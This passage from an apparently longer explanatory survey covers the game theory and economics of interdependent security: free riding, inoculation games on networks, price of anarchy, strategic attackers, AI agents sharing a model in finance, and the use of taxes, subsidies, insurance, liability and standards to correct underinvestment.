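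In Mexico, thieves did know which cars had the same device, because Ford installed it in every new car of certain models in four states and its dealers advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to compare thefts before and after the programme began, allowing for trends in each state. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the programme, so nearly a fifth of the prevented thefts moved there.

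Visible protection still prevented far more thefts than it displaced. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase in thefts of other models, which suggests that many thieves wanted parts for particular cars and could not easily switch. Displacement should be greater when attackers can easily substitute one victim for another, as when they hijack computers to send spam.

### When it helps to expect nothing from a partner

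The Nash equilibrium is a poor outcome under total effort because each participant counts on the others. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, examine players who instead assume the worst about their partner. Each of two players chooses the probability $x_i$ that its own protective measure works, and the system is safe if at least one measure works. The chance that both fail is $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$. As in the example of the five firms, each player's effort multiplies down the probability of a breach. Player $i$'s payoff is

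$$V\,[1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)] - \frac{c}{2}x_i^2,$$

where $V$ is the value of a safe system and $c$ sets the cost of protection.

When $V = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, each player chooses $V/(V+c) = 1/3$ in the Nash equilibrium, the system is safe 56% of the time, and each player's payoff is 0.22. A player who prepares for the worst case, in which the partner makes no effort, chooses $V/c = 1/2$. If both do so, the system is safe 75% of the time and each gets 0.25, the highest average payoff the two could achieve.

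Both players do better because their pessimism stops them from free riding. Hargreaves Heap and Seven proved that pessimism helps them when $V/c$ is below about 0.78. Above that level, they duplicate too much of each other's work. At $V = 0.9$, for example, each would choose an effort of 0.9 and get a payoff of 0.49, compared with 0.54 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

Two players who reason strategically will not stay at an effort of 1/2, because if one does, the other can raise its payoff from 0.25 to 0.28 by cutting its effort to 1/4. The result is therefore most relevant to organisations that always plan as if their partners had no security.

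### Signs that distinguish the systems

Incident records and security tests can help an analyst tell which kind of system the organisations share:

| System | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Total effort | Everybody's risk changes a little when any one participant does more or less |
| Weakest link | Breaches at careful participants start with the most careless one |
| Best shot | Harm occurs only when every copy, route or check fails together |
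| Weakest target | The least protected suffer most of the attacks, and attacks on others rise when one participant improves its defences |

Averages can hide the last of these signs. A firm that installs a defence and sees fewer attacks may conclude that it has made everyone safer, when the attackers have moved to its neighbours. The Mexican study found displacement only because it included places without the programme.

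Misjudging how security depends on the firms' efforts can be expensive. Suppose a central authority controls the budgets of the five firms. Its best plan is to have one firm spend 3.91 if security depends on total effort or best shot, but to have each firm spend 2.30 if it depends on the weakest link.

| Total cost if the system is really | One firm spends 3.91 | Each firm spends 2.30 |
|---|---|---|
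| Total effort | 4.91 | 11.51 |
| Best shot | 4.91 | 16.51 |
| Weakest link | 53.91 | 16.51 |

Mistaking a weakest-link system for one of the other two adds about 37 to the total cost, while the opposite mistake adds about 7 or 12. An authority that cannot tell which system it has should therefore have every firm spend 2.30 in this example, unless it thinks a weakest link is fairly unlikely. Neither plan suits a weakest-target game, because five equally protected firms are equally good targets.

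Grossklags and colleagues also warn that employees may come to ignore a policy that demands the same effort from everyone if that effort is pointless. They cite a survey in which 35% of white-collar employees admitted breaking security rules. They note that managers can sometimes change the system itself. For example, replacing a shared firewall with separate ones gives each department a stronger reason to look after its own, though it may cost more.

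Many real systems fit different models for different threats. A company may have several data centres, any one of which can keep its website running, but an attacker who steals a single administrator's password could get into all of them. The data centres are a best-shot system against power cuts and a weakest-link system against password theft, so the analyst should assess each threat separately.

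Laszka and colleagues add that the total-effort model assumes every participant affects every other equally, although firms deal with only some of the others. One remedy is to replace the simple sum with a weighted one,

$$F_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j,$$

where $w_{ij}$ measures how much firm $j$'s effort matters to firm $i$. A supplier with direct access to a company's network would have a large weight, and a firm that never exchanges data with it would have a weight of zero.

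## Finding who should be protected in a connected network

A weighted sum can describe how much a firm depends on the companies it deals with, but a worm can also reach the firm through companies it doesn't deal with. Unlike the danger in the baggage model, an infection can keep spreading from one computer to the next, so the value of protecting a computer depends on its position in the whole network.

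### The inoculation game

*Inoculation Strategies for Victims of Viruses* (Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy, 2005) models a network of $n$ separately owned computers. Each owner either buys perfect protection at a cost of $C$ or risks an infection that costs $L$. A virus then starts at a random computer. If that computer is unprotected, the virus infects it and spreads along every link between unprotected computers.

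The protected computers divide the rest into exposed groups, whose members can all infect one another. A computer in a group of $k$ catches the virus if it starts anywhere in that group, so its owner expects to lose $kL/n$. Protection is worth buying if this is more than $C$, which is the case when the group has more than

$$t = \frac{Cn}{L}$$

members. The owners are therefore in a Nash equilibrium if no exposed group has more than $t$ members and every protected computer would be in a group of at least $t$ if its owner dropped the protection. If $m$ owners buy protection and the exposed groups have $k_1, k_2, \dots$ members, the total cost is

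$$Cm + \frac{L}{n}\sum_j k_j^2.$$

One example is a star of ten computers, in which a hub links to nine leaves that have no links to one another. Protection costs 1 and an infection costs 2, so $t = 5$. Both rows of the table are equilibria.

| Protected | Exposed groups | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leaves | The hub and four leaves together | 5 | 5 | 10 |
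| The hub | Nine leaves, each on its own | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

In the first equilibrium, each exposed owner expects to lose 1, the same as the price of protection, and a leaf that dropped its protection would expect to lose 1.2. In the second, each leaf expects to lose only 0.2, while the hub would expect to lose 2 if it dropped its protection. The owners spend five times as much in the first equilibrium, which is the worse of the two. An auditor who counted protected computers would prefer the first, even though the wrong computers are protected.

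Which equilibrium the owners reach depends on who decides first. Aspnes and colleagues proved that if owners switch one at a time to a better choice, they reach an equilibrium within $2n$ switches. Suppose nobody in the star has protection and the owners decide in random order. If the hub's owner is among the first five to decide, that owner buys protection, and any leaves that already bought it can then drop it. Otherwise, the first five leaves buy protection and the hub's owner no longer gains from buying it. Each outcome has a 50% chance.

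A small payment to the right owner can change the outcome. If protection costs 1.1 instead of 1, the hub's owner loses 0.1 by buying it in the worse equilibrium. Paying the owner slightly more than 0.1 would lower the total cost from 10.5 to 2.9. One payment would suffice, because the hub's owner wants to keep the protection once the leaves' owners drop theirs.

Owners also accept larger exposed groups than they should. Protecting one member of a group of $k$ saves that owner $kL/n$ but saves the whole group at least $(2k-1)L/n$, because the others are left in a smaller group. In the social optimum, an exposed group of two or more therefore has at most $(t+1)/2$ members, about half the size that an equilibrium allows.

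### How the shape of the network affects the cost

The price of anarchy in the star of ten is 10/2.8, or about 3.6. In a star of 1,000 with the same prices, the worst equilibrium costs 1,000 and the optimum about 3, so the price of anarchy is about 334. Aspnes and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the number of computers, but no faster. The result assumes that every owner faces the same $C$ and $L$, that these stay fixed as the network grows, and that the virus starts at random and spreads without limit.

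A star is an extreme case because so much depends on one machine. In *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023) proved that if no computer has more than $\Delta$ links, the price of anarchy grows no faster than $\sqrt{n\Delta}$. They also constructed networks that reach this rate when protection costs at least as much as an infection and $n$ is at least $4\Delta - 2$.

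When protection and infection each cost 1 per computer, a star and a ring of 100 computers both have an equilibrium in which nobody buys protection and the total cost is 100. Protecting only the star's hub cuts the total to about 2. The best plan for the ring is to protect every tenth computer, which costs 10 and leaves an expected loss of 8.1, for a total of 18.1. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the lowest possible cost, is therefore about 50 in the star and 5.5 in the ring.

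Cheaper protection does not solve the problem. DiCicco and colleagues showed that, for any price $C$ between $L/n$ and $L$, the star has an equilibrium in which every owner randomises and the total cost is $Cn$. In the star of 1,000, halving the price reduces the cost of this equilibrium to 500, but it also reduces the optimum to about 2.5, so the price of anarchy is still about 200.

How the infection spreads matters more. Suppose it starts at two computers, and any other computer becomes infected only if at least two of its neighbours are. A leaf in the star has only one neighbour, so it is safe unless the infection starts there. The star's price of anarchy then no longer grows with its size, but DiCicco and colleagues found other networks where it still grows.

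In *Existence Theorems and Approximation Algorithms for Generalized Network Security Games*, Kumar, Rajaraman and colleagues limit how many links an infection can cross. If it can cross only one and all owners face the same costs, the price of anarchy is at most $\Delta + 1$. They also proved that if spread is unlimited and costs are equal, the price of anarchy is low in networks with high expansion, where every set of up to half the computers has many neighbours outside it. Protecting a small set of computers cannot break up such a network, so even the best plan is expensive.

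### When firms choose how much to invest

Owners in the inoculation game either buy protection or do not. Laszka and colleagues describe a model by Libin Jiang, Venkat Anantharam and Jean Walrand in which each firm can spend any amount and benefits from a weighted sum of everybody's effort, which they call effective investment. Firm $i$'s expected cost is

$$L_i P_i\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}x_j\Big) + C_i x_i,$$

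where $x_i$ is its effort, $C_i$ is the cost of a unit of effort, and $w_{ij}$ is again the weight of firm $j$'s effort for firm $i$. The risk $P_i$ falls as the weighted sum rises, with diminishing returns. Under these conditions,

$$\text{price of anarchy} \le \max_k\left(1 + \sum_{i \ne k}\frac{w_{ik}}{w_{ii}}\cdot\frac{C_i}{C_k}\right).$$

Each term in the sum compares the protection firm $i$ gets from a dollar spent by firm $k$ with the protection it gets from a dollar of its own. In equilibrium, spending another dollar would save firm $i$ at most a dollar. The expression in brackets is therefore the most that all the firms together could save if firm $k$ spent one more dollar. The same limit applies to each further dollar firm $k$ spends, because returns diminish.

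Suppose a software supplier's effort counts half as much for each of its ten customers as the customer's own effort does, the customers don't affect anyone else, and effort costs everybody the same. The bound is then $1 + 10 \times 0.5 = 6$. If the supplier's effort costs twice as much as the customers', the bound falls to 3.5.

The price of anarchy reaches this bound in the worst case, but the bound can be far too high for a particular group. For the five firms that share a total-effort system, the bound is 5, while the actual price of anarchy is 1.49. An analyst can use the bound to rule out a serious problem when the weights on other firms are small, but a high bound does not show that there is one.

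Jiang and his co-authors also modelled harmful traffic between firms. If a firewall works equally well in both directions, the price of anarchy depends on how unbalanced the traffic is. For two firms with equal losses, its bound is 2 if they send each other the same amount and 11 if one sends ten times as much as it receives. The heavy sender has little reason to filter traffic that mostly endangers the other firm.

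### Infections that come back

In what epidemiologists call an SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a computer can catch the same virus again after somebody has cleaned it. In a game by Jasmina Omic, Ariel Orda and Piet Van Mieghem, which Laszka and colleagues also survey, each owner pays for how quickly infected machines recover. Above a certain recovery speed, called the epidemic threshold, the infection dies out.

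Omic and her co-authors proved that selfish owners never go beyond this threshold in equilibrium. Suppose an infected computer would pass the virus to one other machine a day if all the others were healthy. The virus dies out if owners clean their machines more than once a day on average. But each owner can then save money by cleaning a little less often, so they cut back until the virus can survive again.

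Better information can lead to more infection. In a model by George Theodorakopoulos and colleagues, owners occasionally learn how widespread the infection is and decide whether to protect themselves. The infection level is higher when they learn this faster, probably because owners who hear sooner that infections are falling also drop their protection sooner.

Marc Lelarge and Jean Bolot studied large random networks in which a computer can catch an infection either directly or from a neighbour. Their method is exact only in the limit, as the number of computers grows and each has few links. If protection is complete and all owners face the same loss, there is only one equilibrium. If protection is weak, then over a range of prices everybody buying it and nobody buying it are both equilibria, and everybody buying it is always better. Vaccination and baggage screening show the same two patterns,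 but here infections can spread through any number of links.

### Why better protection can have fewer buyers

Lelarge also found that improving a security product without changing its price can reduce the share of people who buy it. Suppose a product costs 2, an infection costs 10, and the product stops a fraction $s$ of infections. If a fraction $x$ of computer owners buy it, an infection reaches a computer with probability $1 - sx$, so buying the product saves an owner $10s(1-sx)$ on average.

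If the product stops half of all infections, it saves an owner at least 2.5 even when everyone else has it, so everyone buys it. If it stops all infections, the saving is $10(1-x)$, which falls to the price of 2 once 80% of owners have it, and the other 20% free ride. The better product still lowers each owner's expected cost from 4.5 to 2, so low adoption does not always mean poor security.

A company with a monopoly has little reason to make the improvement. If it can set any price in this example, it earns the most by selling the weaker product to every owner for 2.5, or the perfect one to half of them for 5. Either way it earns an average of 2.5 per owner, so it would not pay anything to develop the better product. Lelarge reached the same conclusion about monopolists in his model.

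In the effective-investment model, better technology does not change the price of anarchy. Doubling the effectiveness of every unit of effort reduces the lowest possible total cost by at most half, so better technology does not remove the need to fix incentives.

### Attackers who choose where to start

So far, infections have started at random. An attacker who chooses the starting point can do more harm. In the worse equilibrium of the ten-computer star, the attacker can always start in the exposed group, which doubles the expected loss from 5 to 10. Firms that know this will invest differently.

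Suppose an attacker targets one of two firms. A firm can stop any fraction $x$ of attacks on it at a cost of $50x^2$, and a successful attack costs it 100. With some probability, the attack then spreads to the other firm and costs that firm 100 too, whatever its defences. A random attacker chooses each firm half the time. A strategic attacker compares their defences, and a firm's chance of being the target falls by 5 percentage points for every 10 points by which its protection exceeds the other's. The table gives the share of attacks that each firm stops.

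| Chance that an attack spreads | Equilibrium, random attacker | Equilibrium, strategic attacker | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 25% | 50% | 64% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With a random attacker, both firms underinvest whenever attacks can spread. If the attacker is strategic, each firm also invests to divert the attack to the other firm. This incentive weakens as spread becomes more likely, because a diverted attack can come back through the other firm. In this example, the firms overinvest against a strategic attacker when the chance of spread is below about 27% and underinvest when it is higher.

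Daron Acemoglu, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar analysed these opposing effects in general networks. They showed that firms may invest more than the social optimum when the attacker strikes where it will do the most damage, because each firm's investment shifts the attack elsewhere. A regulator should therefore not assume that linked firms all spend too little. Individual firms can also overspend when attacks are random, as the five protected leaves do in the star.

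### Designing the network as well as its defences

Most firms cannot choose the links in their network, but an organisation that owns its network can. Sanjeev Goyal and Adrien Vigier modelled a designer who chooses both the links and where to put the defences. An adversary then attacks, and can use each computer it captures to reach the next. In a wide range of cases, the best design is a star with all the defences at the hub.

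That result depends on how much the designer values connection. Goyal and Vigier assume that the value of a connected group rises more than in proportion to its size, so splitting the network loses a lot of value. In the inoculation game, links have no value. Cutting all of them in the ten-computer example would reduce the total cost to 2, compared with 2.8 for the star with a protected hub, but the computers could no longer communicate.

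If the ten computers have to stay connected, a star is much cheaper to protect than a ring, for which the best plan costs 6 at the same prices. However, the star can cost 10 if the hub's owner decides alone. A star therefore suits a company that controls its own hub but is risky for a group of firms that depend on a hub none of them controls.

Trajanovski et al. (2017), in *Designing Virus-Resistant, High-Performance Networks*, found that when each participant chooses its own links, the equilibria range from trees, which have just enough links to connect everyone, to complete networks, in which everyone has a link to everyone else. The price of anarchy was small in most of their cases, so a network that participants build themselves need not be much worse than the best possible one.

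### What a computer can work out

Finding one equilibrium of the inoculation game is easy, because owners who keep switching to better choices soon reach one. Kumar and colleagues extended this result to owners with different costs and to infections that are more likely to start at some computers than others. But Aspnes and colleagues proved that finding the cheapest or most expensive equilibrium is NP-hard, and so is finding the social optimum. An analyst can therefore predict one possible outcome for a large network without knowing how much worse another might be.

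If an infection can cross more than one link but only a limited number, a network may have no equilibrium in fixed choices. Kumar and colleagues give an example with nine computers, three of which, A, B and C, might buy protection. If only A has protection, C buys it too. A then drops its protection, which leads B to buy it and C to drop it, and the cycle never ends. Deciding whether a given network has such an equilibrium is NP-complete.

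When an infection can spread without limit, a method by Aspnes and colleagues finds a solution that costs at most $O(\log^2 n)$ times the social optimum. Kumar and colleagues reduced this factor to $O(\log n)$. If the infection can cross at most $d$ links, their method finds a solution that costs at most $2d$ times the optimum.

Kumar and colleagues also simulated owners' choices on two kinds of random network, one resembling wireless networks and the other the Internet. When infections could cross only one link, the equilibria cost at most 1.3 times a lower bound on the optimum. With unlimited spread, the equilibria cost about 7 times the bound. In their abstract, they call the costs "comparable to the social optimum" in both cases. This is hard to reconcile with the second figure, although the true gap may be smaller because the optimum may be above the lower bound.

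All these methods assume that owners want to reduce their own costs. Thomas Moscibroda and colleagues added malicious players who pretend to be ordinary owners, and showed that two of them are always enough to stop an inoculation game from reaching a stable outcome. Malicious players can also help if the other owners know about them, because fear of infection leads those owners to buy more protection.

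### Training a neural network to find the equilibrium

Analysts often need to solve the same game many times, for example to see which firm's costs a subsidy should reduce. *BRAID* is designed for this. In its simplest version, firm $i$'s best response is

$$e_i = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{c_i} - \sum_{j \ne i} X_{ij}e_j\Big),$$

where $e_i$ is its effort, $c_i$ its unit cost and $X_{ij}$ the weight it gives to firm $j$'s effort. With a cost of 0.5, a firm wants a weighted total of 2, so if its neighbours provide 0.8, it adds 1.2. The usual method starts with a guess and repeatedly moves every firm part of the way towards its best response. BRAID replaces this with a neural network that passes information along the links for a fixed number of rounds, 12 to 20 depending on the size of the game.

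The researchers trained it on games that the usual method had already solved, then tested it on 1,500 new ones for each setting. With 3 to 200 firms, the average error was below 0.5% for two of the three payoff types and below 2% for the third. The predicted effect of a change in a firm's costs was off by 2% to 7%. The predicted effect of a change in the strength of a link was off by 11% to 17% in most settings and by up to 31% in the hardest.

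BRAID was up to 43 times as fast as the usual method when BRAID ran on a graphics processor and the usual method ran on an ordinary one. When both ran on the same ordinary processor, BRAID was 34 times as fast with 3 firms and 5.5 times as fast with 100. The usual method takes only about a tenth of a second when it works, so the speedup matters mainly to analysts who need thousands of solutions.

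The tests cover a narrow range of games. The networks are random, almost every firm invests something, and each size of network needs its own trained model. The researchers also replaced any game that the usual method could not solve. This excludes unsolved games just as deleting them would, so the tests may still be biased towards easy games, although the researchers say that replacement avoids this. BRAID's accuracy on the excluded games is unknown, and an alternative to the usual method would be most useful for those games.

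### A defender who learns and an attacker who knows how

A defender can also learn from experience instead of calculating an equilibrium. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* tests how an attacker could exploit such a defender in a network of three assets. The assets are worth 10, 10 and 20 on their own, and 11, 7 and 22 once their influence on one another is included. In each round, the attacker can attack one asset and the defender can protect one. Losing an asset changes how vulnerable and valuable the others are.

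The defender uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how well each action works in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. This method treats the attacker as part of the environment, which is the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The attacker knows the learning method and sees every move, so it can reconstruct the defender's estimates and calculate how likely the defender is to make each possible next move.

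This attacker consistently did better than one that used Q-learning itself. It also did better than one that knew the defender's estimates but looked only one round ahead, so part of its advantage came from planning for how the defender would learn. When the defender chose more randomly, the all-knowing attacker's advantage over the Q-learning attacker shrank, but both attackers gained more overall. Random choices make a defender harder to predict, but they also lead it to protect the wrong asset more often.

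Few real attackers could see every move and know every setting of the learning algorithm, and the network has only three assets. The experiment is best read as a worst case for a defender who learns without considering that the attacker may be learning too.

### AI agents in finance

Banks and other financial firms may come to depend on AI agents, AI systems that act as well as make predictions. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study what happens when many such agents share the same model and can affect one another. A flaw in that model could hit all of them at once, and adding more agents of the same kind would not spread the risk.

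The underinvestment theorem concerns prevention, such as removing an agent's ability to take a catastrophic action. When firms decide separately and harm can spread between them, they spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall is proportional to how far the harm spreads. For example, if an incident would cost a bank 10 and the rest of the system 30, the bank counts only a quarter of the benefit of preventing it.

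Nagaraj and Lee say that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but this follows from their assumption that no review can intercept an irreversible action. The assumption is reasonable for a payment that becomes final immediately, but less reasonable if a bank can hold large payments for an hour, which gives monitoring time to work.

The theorem also depends on how attackers behave. Nagaraj and Lee assume that an attacker with a fixed amount of effort responds to better detection by concentrating on irreversible actions. They show that the risk from a shared model rises with the number of agents using it if the attacker's reward grows in proportion to that number while the cost of the attack stays the same. Their numerical values are only illustrative, so the theorem gives a reason to expect underinvestment but no estimate of its size.

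## Changing incentives with insurance, liability, taxes and standards

Firms that count only their own benefit from prevention spend too little on it, whether they run AI agents or transfer baggage. A regulator, an insurer or an industry association can try to correct this by making it cheaper for a firm to invest in security or more expensive to neglect it.

In the baggage model, when screening costs each of the two airlines 95, they pay 190 in total if both screen. But if each expects the other not to screen, neither does, and the total cost is 560.

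### Taxes and subsidies

Suppose the government charges a tax $t$ to any airline that does not screen, and nobody screens yet. An airline that starts screening pays $c$ and still expects to lose $X$ from transferred bags. An airline that doesn't start expects to pay $pL + (1-p)X + t$. Screening is cheaper when

$$t > c - p(L - X).$$

With two airlines, $X$ is 200 and the tax must be just over 15. With ten, $X$ is about 183 and the tax must be about 13.3. Kunreuther and Heal, who derived the formula, note that a subsidy of the same size has the same effect on the airlines' decisions. But a tax that works raises no money, because every airline screens to avoid it, while a subsidy of 15 to each of two airlines costs the government 30.

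The government can halve that bill by paying only one of them. If airline A gets slightly more than 15, it screens even if it expects B not to. Screening is then worth 100 to B instead of 80, so B pays the cost of 95 itself. A would now lose 5 by stopping, so the government can end the payment.

With ten airlines, seven have to start before the other three follow. If the government signs them up one at a time under binding contracts, the payment it has to make falls from 13.3 for the first airline to 11.5 for the second and 1.5 for the seventh. The seven payments total about 53, and the ten airlines' total cost falls from about 2,650 to 950.

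These cheaper measures work only when each airline would screen if the others did. If screening costs 150, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma. The tax must then exceed 70 to persuade the first airline to screen, and it must stay at 50 or more afterwards. A subsidy would have to go to both airlines and continue indefinitely.

The formula gives the smallest tax that makes everyone invest, even when investing costs more than the losses it prevents. If screening cost 400, a tax slightly above 320 would make both airlines screen, and they would spend 800 to prevent expected losses of 560. A regulator therefore has to estimate the losses as well as the costs. Firms know their own costs best, and they gain by exaggerating them if a subsidy depends on the costs they report.

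Where firms choose how much to spend, the right subsidy depends on how their efforts combine. Each of the five firms in the total-effort example considers only a fifth of the benefit of its spending. A subsidy covering four fifths of the cost raises their total spending from 2.30 to the social optimum of 3.91. In a weakest-link system, the same subsidy could lead all five to spend 3.91 each, which would raise the total cost to 20.6, from 16.5 in the best equilibrium without the subsidy. Those firms need assurance that the others will also spend enough, which a subsidy does not provide.

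### Why competing insurers ignore harm to others

An insurer can reward a client for good security with a lower premium. Kunreuther and Heal explain that competition limits this reward because each insurer pays only for its own client's losses, whoever caused them. If airline A starts screening and B does not, A's insurer saves 80 and can afford a discount of at most 80. B's insurer saves 180, but A gets none of that, so it still refuses to pay 95 for screening.

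A single insurer covering both airlines would save the whole 260, so it could offer A a large enough discount. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that social insurance would get everyone to screen if screening cost less than $pL$, which is 100 here. But their model supports a higher limit of 280 per airline, because the insurer saves 560 when both screen and would gain by paying for screening at any lower cost.

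However, an insurer with enough clients to care about infections passing between them may also receive claims from all of them after the same worm. According to *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, a major concern in designing cyberinsurance was that a single Internet event could damage many policyholders at once.

### What the insurer cannot see

Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else bears the loss. The firm in the Gordon–Loeb example invests $145,000 to reduce an expected loss of $600,000. If it buys a policy that covers 80% of any loss, at a premium that does not depend on its security, it bears only a fifth of the loss from a breach. Its best investment then falls to about $9,500, and the probability that an attack succeeds rises from 24.5% to about 55%. If the insurer could observe the investment and adjust the premium accordingly, the firm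 would go back to investing $145,000.

Adverse selection arises when insurance attracts the riskiest customers and the insurer cannot tell who they are. Suppose half of all firms expect to lose 10 a year and half expect to lose 30. A premium of 20 would cover the average loss, but many of the safer firms will think it too expensive. If they all leave, the insurer has to charge 30.

### Whether insurance raises or lowers security

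Bolot and Lelarge, in *Cyber Insurance as an Incentive for Internet Security*, argued for insurance as a way to get Internet users to protect themselves. Marotta, Martinelli and colleagues, in *Cyber-Insurance Survey*, put this incentive first among the expected benefits of insurance, because a client who invests in security can pay a lower premium.

Nikhil Shetty and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion in *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security*. In most versions of their model, no insurance market exists when competing insurers cannot observe their clients' security. Where a market does exist, policies cover only a minor part of the damage, and the network is less secure than it would be without insurance.

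Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu (2018), in *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies*, trace such disagreements to different assumptions about the market. The table lists the results they review, with their own in the last row.

| Insurers | Buying insurance | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| Competing | Compulsory | Often lower |
| Competing, able to observe clients' security | Voluntary | Can be higher |
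| A monopolist that maximises social welfare | Compulsory | Can be higher |
| A monopolist that maximises profit and cannot observe security | Voluntary | No higher |
| A monopolist that maximises profit and checks security first | Voluntary | Lower for a lone firm, but can be higher for firms that affect one another |

Insurance can reduce a lone firm's investment in security even if the insurer measures that security perfectly. A firm that dislikes risk invests partly to make its losses more predictable. Suppose effort $x$ costs 1 per unit, the expected loss is $10e^{-x}$, and the uncertainty bothers the firm as much as a further expected loss of $5e^{-x}$. Without insurance, its best effort is $\ln 15$, or about 2.71. Full insurance removes the firm's uncertainty, and a risk-neutral insurer does not mind taking it on. The best contract therefore requires an effort of only $\ln 10$, or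 about 2.30. The firm is less secure, but it and the insurer are better off together.

When firms affect one another, an insurer can also sell each firm a commitment from the others. In the example of the two airlines, each expects to lose 280 if neither screens. If screening costs 150, each would pay up to 130 for a policy that requires both to screen. The insurer would never face a claim, but the policy would bind the other airline. Khalili and colleagues call this selling commitment, and it explains why their model has an insurance market even for firms that don't mind risk.

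In the airline example, the sale depends on what happens if one airline refuses. If A thinks B will screen anyway, A expects to pay 100 by refusing and at least 150 by signing. The insurer must therefore convince A that B's contract will lapse if A doesn't sign.

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) reviews models of cyber insurance and concludes that in most of them, insurance gives firms no extra incentive to protect themselves, and that some firms buy it instead of investing in security. It suggests that regulators may have to use fines and rebates, compulsory insurance or minimum levels of investment.

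### What insurers ask of their clients

Real insurers try to observe security. Woods and Simpson (2018), in *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments*, cite evidence that cover depends on an applicant's security and that insurers may give discounts for controls they specify. Callegaro and colleagues (2025) describe contracts that increasingly combine compensation with prevention requirements and security services. The insurer or a partner firm may provide the prevention, which is particularly useful to small companies without their own experts.

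Checking a client thoroughly is expensive. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* gives prices of \$20,000 to \$25,000 for a security assessment in 2000. An assessment at that price would be well worth buying for the firm in the Gordon–Loeb example, where moral hazard adds about \$167,000 to the combined cost of breaches and security, but not for a shop with a \$2,000 premium. Marotta and colleagues suggest that a certificate or compliance with a security standard may be the simplest evidence for an insurer to use. The discount then rewards holding the certificate, so its effect on security depends on how good the certification test is.

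Insurers also need to know which controls prevent losses. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing regime* (2023) identifies the lack of good data on past losses as the most important difficulty for its analysis, and examines a rule that would make insurers share their data. Such a rule could weaken each insurer's incentive to collect accurate data, since its competitors would benefit too.

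Exclusions matter as much as discounts. According to *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, early policies had exclusions aimed at losses that spread between systems. An insurer that does not pay for such losses has no financial reason to prevent them. Inadequate cover also deters buyers. In a 2015 survey of European companies that Marotta and colleagues cite, 47% said they did not buy cyber insurance because it did not adequately cover their risks, while 20% found it too expensive.

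This evidence covers only what contracts contain. To find out whether insurance makes firms safer, a researcher would have to compare breaches at similar firms with and without it, because insurers that turn away careless applicants will have safer clients even if insurance changes nobody's behaviour.

### Liability and the problem of tracing cause

A court could make an airline pay for the damage that its unscreened bags do to others. Suppose investigators can trace a transferred bomb to the airline that first accepted it with probability $r$, and that airline then pays the victim's whole loss. If B does not screen, A should screen when

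$$c < 80 + 200r.$$

With perfect tracing, the threshold is 280, the same as the cost below which screening by both airlines lowers the total. Tracing 7.5% of transferred bombs would be enough to make screening worthwhile at a cost of 95, rising to 35% at a cost of 150.

Even modest rates may be hard to reach. Kunreuther and Heal point out that after an explosion, it would be hard to tell whether the bomb was in a transferred bag or one of the airline's own. They knew of no court that had held one party liable to another for failing to invest in protection. They also cite a New York ruling under which a person who negligently sets fire to a building owes damages to its owner, but not to the owners of other buildings the fire reaches.

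Higher damages can make up for poor tracing. If investigators trace one bomb in ten and screening costs 150, damages of slightly more than 3.5 times the loss would restore the incentive to screen. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A small software supplier whose flaw costs its customers \$500 million may go bankrupt after paying \$5 million, so it has little reason to worry about the rest.

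### Minimum standards and audits

A standard requires everybody to invest. The regulator doesn't have to work out what each firm expects the others to do, but it has to know that the required measure is worth its cost. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of building codes in places prone to natural disasters. A collapsed building harms its owner and also disrupts the local economy, and a developer may not take the wider disruption into account.

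Standards work poorly when firms differ a lot. Suppose screening costs airline A 95 and airline B 400. The total cost is 495 if both must screen, but 395 if only A does, including the expected losses from B's bags. A tax of 200 on airlines that do not screen would produce this cheaper result, because A would screen and B would pay the tax.

A standard also needs enforcement. When screening costs 150 and the other airline complies, an airline that secretly stops screening saves a net 50. Audits deter this if the probability of being caught times the fine exceeds 50. If auditors visit a tenth of airlines and always spot violations, the fine must exceed 500, or 1,000 if they miss half the violations.

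The auditor's incentives also matter. Laszka and colleagues observe that developers of security products pay the firms that certify those products, and that products of questionable quality get certified as a result. Because buyers can't easily judge quality themselves, good products may then lose out to cheaper, worse ones, as in George Akerlof's analysis of used cars.

### A law that requires baggage screening

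After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress required airlines to have all checked bags screened for bombs. The Transportation Security Administration, a federal agency, now does the screening, so airlines no longer make the choice that Kunreuther and Heal modelled.

The law removes both the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination problem, but the model cannot show that the law is worth its cost. Suppose screening costs \$100 million a year per airline and a bombing costs \$5 billion. The law pays for itself only if it lowers each airline's yearly chance of a bombing by at least two percentage points. If the reduction is smaller, the law is worth its cost only if it also prevents enough harm that this calculation omits, such as people avoiding air travel after an attack.

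One country's law may not reach every airline whose bags end up on its planes. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am 103, for example, began its journey in Malta. Suppose the law covers only airline A. If screening costs 95, A's expected cost first rises from 280 to 295, but airline B then screens voluntarily and both are better off. If screening costs 150, B does not screen, so A's expected cost rises to 350 while B's falls to 100. The total still falls from 560 to 450, but A's government may find it hard to defend a law whose benefits all go to a foreign airline.

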